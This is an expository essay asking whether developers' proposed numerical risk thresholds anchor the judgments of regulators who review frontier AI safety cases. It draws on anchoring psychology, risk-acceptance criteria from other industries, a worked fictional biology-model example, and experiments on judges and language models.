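# Do Developers' Own Numerical Risk Thresholds Anchor the Regulators Who Review Their Safety Cases?

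## Safety cases, risk thresholds and the question of anchoring

A safety case is a document that lays out the reasons and evidence for considering a system safe enough for a particular use. The developer or operator writes it, and someone else reviews it before a major decision such as licensing a reactor or releasing a product. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers, health services and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted it. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

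Judging whether a system is safe enough requires a standard. A regulator usually sets it, often as a maximum yearly probability of death or disaster. Where no regulator has done so, the developer can propose the standard and then argue that the system meets it. The reviewer then sees the developer's number before making a judgment. Psychologists have known for half a century that a number seen first can pull a later judgment toward it, an effect they call anchoring. It is much less clear whether anchoring affects professional reviewers of safety cases, and whether the effect is large enough to change their decisions.

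### What a safety case contains and who reviews it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments break the main claim, that the system meets those objectives, into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports the smaller claims with test results, mathematical models, expert judgments or records of how the developer works. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the system and how long the case stays valid. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

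A good safety case also records doubts about its own claims, which specialists call defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent that lists defeaters next to the claims they could undo, along with "warrants", which state what each step of the argument depends on. Reviewers sometimes decide questions other than release. In this example, the decision-maker has to decide whether to fund further work, so the case shows only that a full safety argument could be made once the company has built the planned controls and gathered the evidence.

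An invented example will help with what follows. A company has trained Heron, a model that answers advanced questions in biology, and wants to sell access to it online. Its main claim is that Heron will add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Three smaller claims support this:

- few groups would try to use Heron for such an attack (evidence: a study of past attacks);
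- Heron's safeguards would stop most of them (evidence: hired testers spent two weeks trying to get past the safeguards);
- Heron's help would rarely turn a failed attempt into a successful one (evidence: a trial in which novices did laboratory tasks with and without the model).

The company cautions that real attackers would have months, while the testers had only two weeks, and that the laboratory tasks may be a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon.

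Heron's case could go to an internal review team, a commissioned auditor or a government body. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer produces the case, a reviewer assesses it and a decision-maker acts on it, though a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. Suppose that a government institute reviews Heron and recommends release or refusal. It has to check that the three smaller claims imply the main one (the company may have left out theft of the model itself, for example) and that the evidence supports the company's claims. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers also repeat some of the tests and, if the company chose its own objective, assess that choice. This last step is easy to skip, because the number at the top of the case looks like part of the question the reviewers were given.

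Feakins and colleagues doubt the quality of current AI safety cases. They point to a published template for an AI cyber-risk case that puts evidence directly under a claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They also complain that most AI cases justify a finished model at release, whereas engineers in older industries build the case from the first design through to decommissioning. They worry about "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision someone has already made. A reviewer who first sees the case when it is complete, with its number already included, has had little chance to form a separate view.

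### The number for acceptable risk and the number for actual risk

The company has supplied two numbers of different kinds. The 1 in 100,000 is a risk threshold, which is a stated level of risk above which an activity is not acceptable. It is usually expressed as the probability of a given harm. Older industries call this a risk acceptance criterion. Choosing one is a value judgment. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list the trade-offs behind any such figure: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. They regard regulators as the most legitimate body to decide these trade-offs.

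The other number is the risk estimate, the level of risk that someone judges the system to pose. It is a judgment of fact, however shaky the facts. Heron's company reaches it by multiplying three figures. It expects one serious attempt to use Heron every fifty years, thinks that one attempt in fifty would get past the safeguards, and thinks that Heron's help would make the difference in one in a hundred of those:

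0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million per year.

That is below the threshold, so the company concludes that it may release the model. The 4 in a million is a residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Without safeguards, the middle factor would be 1 and the risk would be 200 in a million, twenty times the threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards and stands in for a risk threshold. Companies like capability thresholds because ability is easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving them from risk thresholds using a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm. For Heron without safeguards, risk equals 0.02 multiplied by the chance that the model's help makes the difference, so it reaches the risk threshold of 1 in 100,000 when that chance is 1 in 2,000. The company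 would then look for the score in its novice trial that corresponds to 1 in 2,000 and require safeguards for any model that scores higher. Heron needs safeguards because its chance is 1 in 100.

The table shows what happens if the company proposes a different risk threshold and nothing else about Heron changes. The last column uses the institute's own estimate. The institute thinks two weeks of testing is too short and assumes that one attempt in ten would get through, which raises the estimated risk to 20 in a million.

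| Risk threshold (per year) | Capability threshold (chance that help makes the difference) | Verdict on the company's estimate, 4 in a million | Verdict on the institute's estimate, 20 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | Accept | Accept |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Accept | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most frontier AI developers use capability thresholds alone. It objects that these capture the possibility of harm but often leave out circumstances such as the number and skill of likely attackers. Using capability thresholds alone also makes the reviewer's job harder, because a test score of, say, 60 percent can have a tolerated level of risk and a guess about how often attacks will occur built into it, and a reviewer who sees only the score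 can contest neither.

A developer has an incentive to set its risk threshold high and its risk estimate low. If it fixes the threshold before it has an estimate, it cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, which Koessler and colleagues count in favour of thresholds. They also concede that a fixed threshold gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the method is uncertain enough to make that easy. They suggest that regulators may have to make their own estimates.

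### The 1974 experiments

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article on the shortcuts people use when they estimate. In the best-known experiment, participants estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel gave 10 and 45 percent when it gave 65. A 55-point gap between arbitrary numbers therefore produced a 20-point gap between estimates, a ratio of 0.36 (later called the anchoring index). Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

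The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people calculate the first few steps and then adjust too little from the result.

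They concluded that the same mechanism leads people to underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a reactor, will fail. Such a system can fail if any one of many parts fails, but people start from the small probability that a single part fails and adjust upward too little. With 100 independent parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is almost 10 percent. A safety case full of small, separately reassuring figures could mislead a reviewer in this way even if the developer never states a total.

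A less famous experiment in the article comes closer to what reviewers do, because some participants judged numbers that others had produced. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group gave a value so low, or so high, that they thought the truth had only a one in ten chance of lying beyond it. A second group received the median values and stated the odds that the truth did not lie beyond them. Consistent judgments would have given odds of 9 to 1, but the second group's median answer was 3 to 1. Neither group was well calibrated. Events that the first group put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, and events that the second group put at 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time. The second group was somewhat closer to the truth here, but its answers differed from the first group's for the same quantities.

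These experiments establish that anchoring exists and that wanting to be accurate does not remove it. We cannot infer from them how large the effect is among regulators, because none of the participants was a professional with weeks to spend on a file, and a wheel of fortune is clearly not an expert source.

### Anchoring, learning, deference and capture

In safety reviews, anchoring occurs when a number seen beforehand pulls a judgment toward it more than the information in that number justifies. The definition includes this last condition because a developer's number, unlike one spun on a wheel of fortune, usually contains information.

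Suppose the institute first estimates that one attempt in ten would get past Heron's safeguards, then reads the company's figure of one in fifty and settles on one in twenty-five. It may simply have learned something, since the company has watched its safeguards at work for months and a sensible reviewer gives weight to that. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about who might attack and why. The institute should therefore give the company's figures more weight on the safeguards than on the number of attackers, and less weight wherever the company gains from a low figure. A reviewer who is learning would make those distinctions, and would ignore a number chosen at random by spinning a wheel.

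Deference means letting someone else decide, which the institute can do without changing its own judgment. It might still believe the right figure is one in ten but record the company's figure, because its rules tell it to accept any reasonable estimate or because it lacks the staff to defend another.

Regulatory capture occurs when interests and dependence lead a regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Buhl and colleagues see a risk of this in safety cases, because subjective review leaves room for undue favours and regulators may build up less expertise of their own when developers do the specifying. They add that rules may not prevent capture, because industry can lobby the people who write them. Capture should make a reviewer lenient whatever number the company writes down, whereas anchoring can also make a reviewer stricter. If the company had pessimistically written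 one in five, an anchored institute would have become stricter than its own reading of the evidence warranted. Researchers can look for this difference, although a reviewer can be captured and anchored at once.

### The question in exact form

With the evidence held fixed, would the reviewer's verdict change if the developer had proposed another number?

The phrase "evidence held fixed" rules out cases in which a company with a stricter threshold also ran better tests. The word "verdict" matters because a judgment can shift without changing the decision. When the institute moved from one in ten to one in twenty-five, its risk estimate fell from 20 to 8 in a million. That drop turns a refusal into an approval if the threshold is 10 in a million, but at a threshold of 1 in a million the institute would have refused Heron either way.

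Some of the change in a reviewer's verdict may be reasonable, so the change alone does not prove anchoring. How much is reasonable depends on whether the developer supplied a risk estimate or a risk threshold. An estimate from a developer who knows the system deserves real weight, but its threshold deserves much less, because running a laboratory gives a company no special insight into how many deaths the public should tolerate. The developer may know what further safeguards would cost, but the reviewer can ask for that directly. If a reviewer's view of acceptable risk rises and falls with the developer's proposed threshold, learning explains little of that change.

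### Why powers of ten matter

A reviewer could more easily resist a developer's threshold if there were an agreed figure to compare it with. There nearly is one for the risk to a single person. Many regulators use a yearly probability of death of 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues, and Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues recommend a similar figure, 3 in 10 million, in *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials*. There is no such agreement on disasters. Across industries and countries, the accepted yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. A British standard for the transport of dangerous substances treats 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels sets these limits at 1 in a billion and 1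 in 100 billion. Heron's company could defend its 1 in 100,000 as lying between the British limits, and a critic could cite the lower Swiss limit and ask for a figure a million times lower.

A developer who proposes a numerical threshold has usually also chosen the period and the harms it covers, and both choices affect how strict the number looks. American aviation rules allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, while nuclear regulators measure risk per year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the aviation limit is equivalent to a yearly risk of 3 in a million, which sounds far less strict. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these limits with 100 in a million for all three together, which is nearly the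 same standard.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have set their thresholds by reviewing and copying those of other industries or countries. Few have worked out an acceptable level of risk from costs and benefits.

On such a scale, even modest anchoring has large effects. Suppose the institute would tolerate a risk of 1 in a million for Heron on its own, the company proposes 1 in 10,000, and the institute moves a third of the way toward the company's figure. If it thinks in powers of ten, it ends at about 4.6 in a million. If it thinks in ordinary differences, it ends at 34 in a million. With a threshold of 4.6 in a million, the institute would approve Heron on the company's estimate of 4 in a million, which it would otherwise have refused. With a threshold of 34 in a million, it would approve Heron even on its own estimate of 20 in a million.

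## Why a developer's number might move a review, in theory

Psychologists have proposed three ways a number could distort a reviewer's judgment. The reviewer might start from it and adjust too little, remember mainly the evidence that fits it, or use the scale of probabilities differently after seeing it. A reviewer whose judgment is not distorted could still follow the number because it contains information, because both sides expect to compromise, or because the rules make it burdensome to depart from it. These explanations make different predictions about random numbers and expert reviewers, so experiments can partly distinguish between them.

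### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, found a way to compare the size of the anchoring effect across questions. They first asked one group to estimate a set of quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers to each question as its low and high anchors. Other people said whether the true value was higher or lower than one of the anchors, and gave their own estimate. The anchoring index is the difference between the average estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchor does. Comparing each group's estimates with those made without an anchor shows whether the high anchor, the low anchor or both had an effect.

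For tiny probabilities, the index only makes sense in logarithms, which count powers of ten:

index = (log of judgment after high number − log of judgment after low number) ÷ (log of high number − log of low number)

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) applies this formula to language models. For reviewers, suppose that one group sees a proposed risk threshold of 1 in 1,000 and on average sets its own at 3 in 10,000, while another sees 1 in 100,000 and on average sets 3 in 100,000. The proposals are two powers of ten apart and the reviewers' thresholds are one power of ten apart, so the index is 0.5. A system with an estimated risk of 5 in 100,000 would pass under the first group's threshold and fail under the second's.

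Without logarithms, the index in this example would be 0.27, and it would barely change if reviewers at the strict end became stricter. If the reviewers who saw 1 in 100,000 had been ten times stricter and set 3 in a million, the ordinary index would rise only to 0.30, while the logarithmic one would double to 1. Ordinary averages have the same weakness. If nine reviewers choose 1 in a million and one chooses 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the figure nearly all chose. Averaging the logarithms gives 2 in a million.

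### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more exact version, in which a person takes the number as a provisional answer and checks whether it is plausible. If it isn't, they move some distance away and check again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who is unsure finds many values plausible, so they stop near the edge of the plausible range closest to the starting number. A reviewer who could believe any figure for Heron's risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 would end up near 1 in a million after reading a very low estimate and near 1 in 10,000 after reading a very high one. The same would happen if the starting number came from a wheel of fortune, provided the reviewer started from it.

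Expertise should shrink this effect without removing it. Lee and Morewedge (2021) distinguish the width of a person's plausible range from anchoring bias, which they measure by how far the person moves into the range from the edge nearest the anchor. Suppose a novice's range spans four powers of ten and an expert's spans one, and both move a quarter of the way in when they should go to the middle. Both are equally biased, but high and low anchors leave the novice's answers a factor of 100 apart and the expert's only a factor of about 3 apart. Experts on a new kind of risk, such as AI-assisted attacks, may have ranges nearly as wide as a novice's.

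If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, and a reviewer with weeks to spend should be fairly safe from its influence. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) models the mind as making a series of guesses in which the influence of the starting point fades gradually. Stopping early leaves a bias but saves time, which can be the best choice when time is valuable. In two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

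In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, Röseler's group could not confirm that time pressure increases anchoring. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of about half or twice the true length, and roughly half of them had to finish the list in about two minutes. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but those with the time limit were not significantly more anchored. In another study, people with seven seconds per answer were no more anchored than people without a limit. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the model, though they suspect that people do adjust their estimates back and forth. They also doubt that the Lieder experiments measured anchoring at all, because the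 tasks differed so much from the usual ones.

None of this work covers anything like a review lasting weeks, but it weakens the main theoretical reason to expect that more time would protect a reviewer from anchoring.

People may also adjust too little from an anchor because a large adjustment feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) tests this by asking participants to consider either a small or a large distance from the anchor. The experimenters openly used the last digit of each participant's phone number to pick the distance. A reviewer with an aversion to large adjustments would see a threshold of 1 in a million as a drastic departure if the developer had proposed 1 in 1,000, and as a modest one if it had proposed 1 in 100,000.

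### Remembering what fits the number

According to the selective accessibility model, anchoring works through memory. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* explains that people who compare a quantity with an anchor look for information compatible with the anchor. A reviewer who asks whether Heron's risk could be as low as 4 in a million thinks of the testers who failed to get past the safeguards and of how rare such attacks have been. When the reviewer makes an estimate, these facts come to mind more easily than reasons for a higher figure. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) reports four studies in support of this model.

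A random number should have the same effect, as long as the person seriously compares it with the true value. Numbers that people merely come across should have little effect, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds small or no effects for them. But a reviewer of a safety case has to compare the risk with the developer's threshold, so this finding gives little reason to think the reviewer would be unaffected.

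The model's prediction for experts is less clear, because they know more reasons for both a high figure and a low one. Good access to the facts is apparently not enough to prevent anchoring. *What have I just done* reports that anchors influenced people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's.

Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the model's central findings, and Röseler and colleagues now consider the model falsified. Even without an effect on memory, a reviewer may end up with one-sided evidence, because a developer who wants approval decides what goes into the safety case. A developer who started from a different number might have gathered and emphasised different evidence, and an experiment that changes only the number would miss this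 effect.

### Using the scale differently

Scale distortion is the idea that an anchor changes how people use numbers but not their view of the thing itself. A reviewer might regard Heron's risk as "low but not negligible" whatever the company writes. The reviewer might express that view as 1 in a million after reading about risks of 1 in 10 million, but as 1 in 10,000 after reading about risks of 1 in 1,000. Even a random number on the same scale would have this effect. Experts should be much less susceptible if they have firm reference points, as a reactor engineer may have for 1 in 100,000 per year. Few people have such reference points for disasters caused by AI.

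If this theory is right, a reviewer's written estimate could shift while the decision stays the same. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007) found this pattern among doctors. Their estimates of the chance of a pulmonary embolism averaged 23 percent after a low anchor and 53 percent after a high one, but their treatment choices did not differ. The verdict in a safety review is more vulnerable to anchoring because the reviewer may have to compare the written estimate with a threshold, so a distorted number can change the verdict even if the reviewer's view of the danger has not changed.

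There is also evidence against scale distortion. In *anchoring without scale distortion*, participants answered twelve questions involving other values on the same scale between seeing the anchor and giving their estimate. The anchor still influenced them, while the number they had considered just before the estimate had little effect. But Röseler and colleagues found no anchoring when participants chose between two answers, and mixed results when they marked a visual scale. This suggests that anchoring depends in some way on writing down a number, though only 60 people took part in the two-answer study.

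### Learning from the number

A reviewer may simply treat the developer's estimate as evidence. How much weight it deserves depends on how reliable the two estimates are. Suppose that both are uncertain by some number of powers of ten, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to be too high or too low. The best way to combine them is a weighted average of their logarithms, in which the developer's estimate gets this justified weight:

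justified weight = own variance ÷ (own variance + developer's variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error. If the reviewer's own estimate is 1 in 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1 power of ten, and the developer's is 1 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2, the justified weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The estimates are two powers of ten apart, so the reviewer should move 0.4 of a power, to about 4 in 10,000. A reviewer who moves halfway, to 1 in 10,000, gives the developer's estimate a weight of 0.5 and makes the risk look four times smaller than it should.

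If reviewers average the developer's estimate with their own in this way, the anchoring index equals the weight they gave it and can be compared directly with the justified weight. An index of 0.5 exceeds a justified weight of 0.2 by 0.3, and learning cannot explain that excess. When reviewers know the number is random, the justified weight is 0 and the whole index is excess. Expert reviewers should usually move less because they are more certain of their own estimates. If the reviewer in the example had a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the justified weight would be only 0.06.

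*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* describes a test for learning. The experimenters present the same numbers once as the output of a random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source, then subtract one index from the other. A judge that learns should respond more to the reliable source. But even a very high index can be reasonable. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that a language model had an index of 0.90 to 1.01 for invented quantities, about which it had no information except the anchor. In the formula, someone who knows nothing has a very large variance, so the justified weight on the anchor is close to 1.

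The formula gives the right weight only if its assumptions hold. If reviewers expect developers to underestimate risks by a factor of ten, they should multiply the developer's estimate by ten before averaging. Shared evidence is a subtler problem, because a company and a reviewer who both rely on the same two weeks of testing will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the justified weight in the example drops from 0.2 to zero, which means the developer's estimate adds nothing to the reviewer's own, however carefully the company worked it out.

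Reviewers could also give a developer's number too little weight. Röseler and colleagues note that people typically discount advice in favour of their own opinion. A stubborn reviewer might have an index of 0.1 when 0.2 would be right.

### Bidding for a compromise

A developer who expects the reviewer to compromise has a reason to propose something more extreme than it wants. Suppose that Heron's company hopes for a threshold of 1 in 100,000, while the institute would choose 1 in a million on its own. If the company expects the institute to meet it halfway in powers of ten, it should propose 1 in 10,000. If it expects the institute to move only a third of the way, it should propose 1 in 1,000. In general:

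log of bid = log of reviewer's figure + (log of desired figure − log of reviewer's figure) ÷ expected weight

The less weight a reviewer gives the developer's number, the more extreme a number the developer has reason to propose. A predictable discount therefore doesn't protect the reviewer, because the developer can offset it in advance. The developer is limited by the risk of losing the reviewer's trust if its number is ridiculous. Companies that deal with the same regulator every year have more to lose this way.

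*Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, a meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, found that opening bids had a significant effect on the deals people reached. A safety review differs from a negotiation because the reviewer does not have to reach a deal and can reject the safety case.

Strategic bidding mainly explains what the developer writes. It works only if the reviewer gives the bid some weight, whether out of bias or because compromise seems fair. A number that everyone knows to be random should have no strategic effect, because it doesn't reflect what anyone wants. An expert reviewer should recognise an inflated bid and treat it as evidence of what the company wants, but as little evidence of the risk. If bidding matters in practice, developers can be expected to propose laxer thresholds to reviewers who tend to compromise than to reviewers who only accept or reject.

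### The developer's number as the default

Rules and workloads can make the developer's number the default. Accepting it may take a reviewer one sentence, while rejecting it may require writing a justification, persuading a manager and perhaps defending the decision in court. A reviewer in that position can sensibly defer to any number that is not clearly wrong.

If the developer's number acts as a default, reviewers whose own figure is close to it should adopt it exactly, and those who disagree strongly enough to accept the trouble of departing from it should use their own. An average can hide this pattern. Suppose that all reviewers privately favour 1 in 10,000 and half of them adopt whatever the developer proposes. When the proposal is 1 in 1,000, their average on a log scale is about 3 in 10,000. When it is 1 in 100,000, the average is about 3 in 100,000. The index is 0.5, the same as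 if every reviewer had moved halfway to the developer's number, so researchers need the individual decisions to tell the two patterns apart.

Even an arbitrary number, such as the result of a wheel spin, would work as a default, but only if the rules gave it that status. Experts would probably depart from the default more often because they can write the justification more easily. If the burden of proof is heavy enough, though, expertise will not help much, because a reviewer can be sure that the number is too lax and still be unable to prove it.

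### What a threshold is worth as evidence

The formula for justified weight applies to risk estimates because both sides are trying to estimate the same true risk. A risk threshold is different. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe an acceptance criterion as the level at which we stop removing risk, and choosing that level is partly a value judgment.

A developer's threshold therefore deserves weight only as evidence of facts such as cost and feasibility. If Heron's company proposes 1 in 100,000, the institute may reasonably infer that 1 in a million would be difficult to achieve, but it would do better to ask why. The company might answer that the extra safeguards would double its costs and block a quarter of legitimate biology questions. The institute should consider these facts when it sets its own threshold, but once it knows them, it should give the company's number no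 further weight.

### Who should choose the threshold

Norway's petroleum regulations require operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) examines this practice using expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. It concludes that the authorities should set any such criteria, because criteria set by industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

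A simplified example with invented figures shows why. A chemical plant brings society $10 million a year in benefits, and an explosion would cost society $10 billion. If we count only expected money, the plant is worthwhile for society as long as the yearly probability of an explosion is below 1 in 1,000. The owner keeps $5 million of the benefits as profit and would lose at most $500 million in an explosion, because that loss would bankrupt it, so the plant is worthwhile for the owner as long as the probability is below 1 in 100. The owner's threshold is ten times laxer because it gets half of the benefits but bears only a twentieth of the losses.

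A company's threshold can also be stricter than society's. A firm that got a twentieth of the benefits and bore half of the losses would set its threshold at 1 in 10,000 and forgo activities that society would want. In this calculation, a company's threshold matches society's only if its share of the benefits equals its share of the losses. For disasters, the company's threshold is more likely to be too lax, because no company can lose more than it owns.

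Review would reduce the problem but not remove it. If a regulator who favours 1 in 1,000 gives the owner's 1 in 100 half the weight on a logarithmic scale, the result is about 3 in 1,000. If the owner foresees this and can get away with proposing 1 in 10, the result is the 1 in 100 the owner wanted.

The argument for public authority is weakest in its reliance on regulators to set thresholds well. Regulators get blamed for disasters but rarely praised for useful products, which may make them stricter than society would want, while captured regulators may be too lenient. They also need to know the benefits and losses to calculate a threshold. Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from elsewhere, as Koessler and colleagues found, so a public threshold may not rest on a better calculation than a private one.

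There is a serious case for letting operators set their own risk thresholds, based on their knowledge and their duty. A regulator who does not know what is achievable may set a threshold so lax that operators ignore cheap improvements, or so strict that nobody can show they meet it. An operator that has to choose and defend its own threshold must also think about its own hazards. If the regulator supplies the number, the operator can aim just below it and point to its compliance after an accident. Slides from Norway's petroleum regulator, the PSA, describe a similar approach, which focuses on robustness and processes for reducing risk and allows operators to define their own criteria.

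But the appeal to knowledge does not refute Abrahamsen and Aven's argument. Even if the owner of the chemical plant knew every cost and probability exactly, it would still choose 1 in 100, because it would bear only a twentieth of the losses. Its knowledge is a good reason to make it disclose the facts. The appeal to duty is stronger, but an operator can fulfil that duty by setting itself a target below a public limit. *Decision modeling and acceptance criteria* takes a similar approach, in which the public limits the ratio of the owner's expected losses to its expected gains. The calculation includes the public's value for a human life, which is based on national income per person, life expectancy and working time.

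Aven and Vinnem (2004) propose judging safety measures by their cost-effectiveness in a wide sense, with no predefined limit on risk. Reviewers would then have no developer's threshold to anchor on, but they would still have to read the developer's figures for what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes, and those figures could also anchor their judgments.

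## Experiments on people and language models that judge someone else's number

A criminal judge hears the sentence a prosecutor requests before choosing one, much as a reviewer reads a developer's figure before forming a view. Both are trained and supposed to be impartial. Experiments suggest that this does not prevent anchoring in judges, but the size of the effect is less certain than the best-known studies imply.

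### Judges and sentencing demands

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments on judges, prosecutors and junior lawyers. Most of them use one of two invented cases, a shoplifting and a rape, which the experimenters wrote with help from legal experts. The files contain medical and psychological opinions and statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses. Experienced judges considered the files realistic and complete, yet their decisions in the same rape case ranged from acquittal to a sentence of five and a half years. That much disagreement leaves plenty of room for an outside number to influence the result.

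In one experiment, a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. The participants were trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. The anchoring index was about 0.35, nearly the same as in the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment. The student had no legal expertise, so very little of this difference can come from judges learning from the demand.

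Englich, Mussweiler and Strack went further in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) by using irrelevant numbers. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years of experience, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as the judge. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences than those who saw three.

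Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in another experiment the researchers had junior lawyers throw dice loaded to give three or nine and write the result into their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Of these lawyers, 79 percent said the number was irrelevant to their decision. Yet the lawyers who threw a nine gave longer sentences on average than those who threw a three. Reviewers who sincerely say they ignored a developer's number may therefore be wrong.

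Researchers often express such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The table gives d for several experiments on legal professionals, as calculated by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021). Some experiments gave one group a high number and the other a low one, while others gave only one group a number.

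| Source of the number | Comparison | Participants | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question about one or three years | High or low | 42 | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | High or low | 39 | 0.71 |
| Demand set by throwing dice | High or low | 52 | 0.80 |
| Defendant's meritless objection | Number or none | 116 | 0.42 |
| Award in a television court show | Number or none | 82 | 0.69 |
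| Inadmissible evidence, first case | Number or none | 100 | 0.58 |
| Inadmissible evidence, second case | Number or none | 75 | 0.86 |

The experiments with random numbers are small. With 39 people in two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if the observed d is above about 0.65. If the true effect were 0.4, most experiments of this size would produce no significant result, and the significant results would exaggerate the effect. Results with other irrelevant numbers also vary. A spectator's shout of "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" strongly influenced judicial trainees in one comparison (d = 0.92) but had little effect in another (d = 0.16).

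Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling more certain of their judgments. Defence lawyers' own sentencing recommendations also moved toward the prosecutor's demand, apparently without their noticing. A safety institute might hire an outside critic to balance a developer's optimism, but if the critic reads the developer's estimate first, the criticism may be milder.

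### Damages, and legal limits on them

Civil courts offer a closer parallel to a developer's proposal, because the plaintiff names an amount and gains if the court awards more. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies of criminal and civil cases, with 8,549 participants. About a quarter of them were legal professionals, counting 244 law students. The average effect size (d) was 0.58 when experimenters compared people given a number with people given none, and 0.91 when they compared people given a high number with people given a low one.

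Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. To adjust for this, Bystranowski and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for a lopsided pattern in the published results and fills in the studies that seem to be missing. It added 14 effect sizes to each group and lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. If judgments follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a d of 0.62 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the high number would give a higher answer than one who saw the low number about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no anchoring.

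The amount that a plaintiff demands had an especially large effect. The average d was 0.82 when a demand was compared with no number and 1.20 when high demands were compared with low ones, before any correction for missing studies. Some of this effect could be reasonable, since people with worse injuries may ask for more. One way to check is to ask participants how serious the injury was. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, Chapman and Bornstein found in 1996 that higher demands led to higher awards without changing how severe participants thought the harm was, which is hard to explain if participants were using the demand to learn about the injury.

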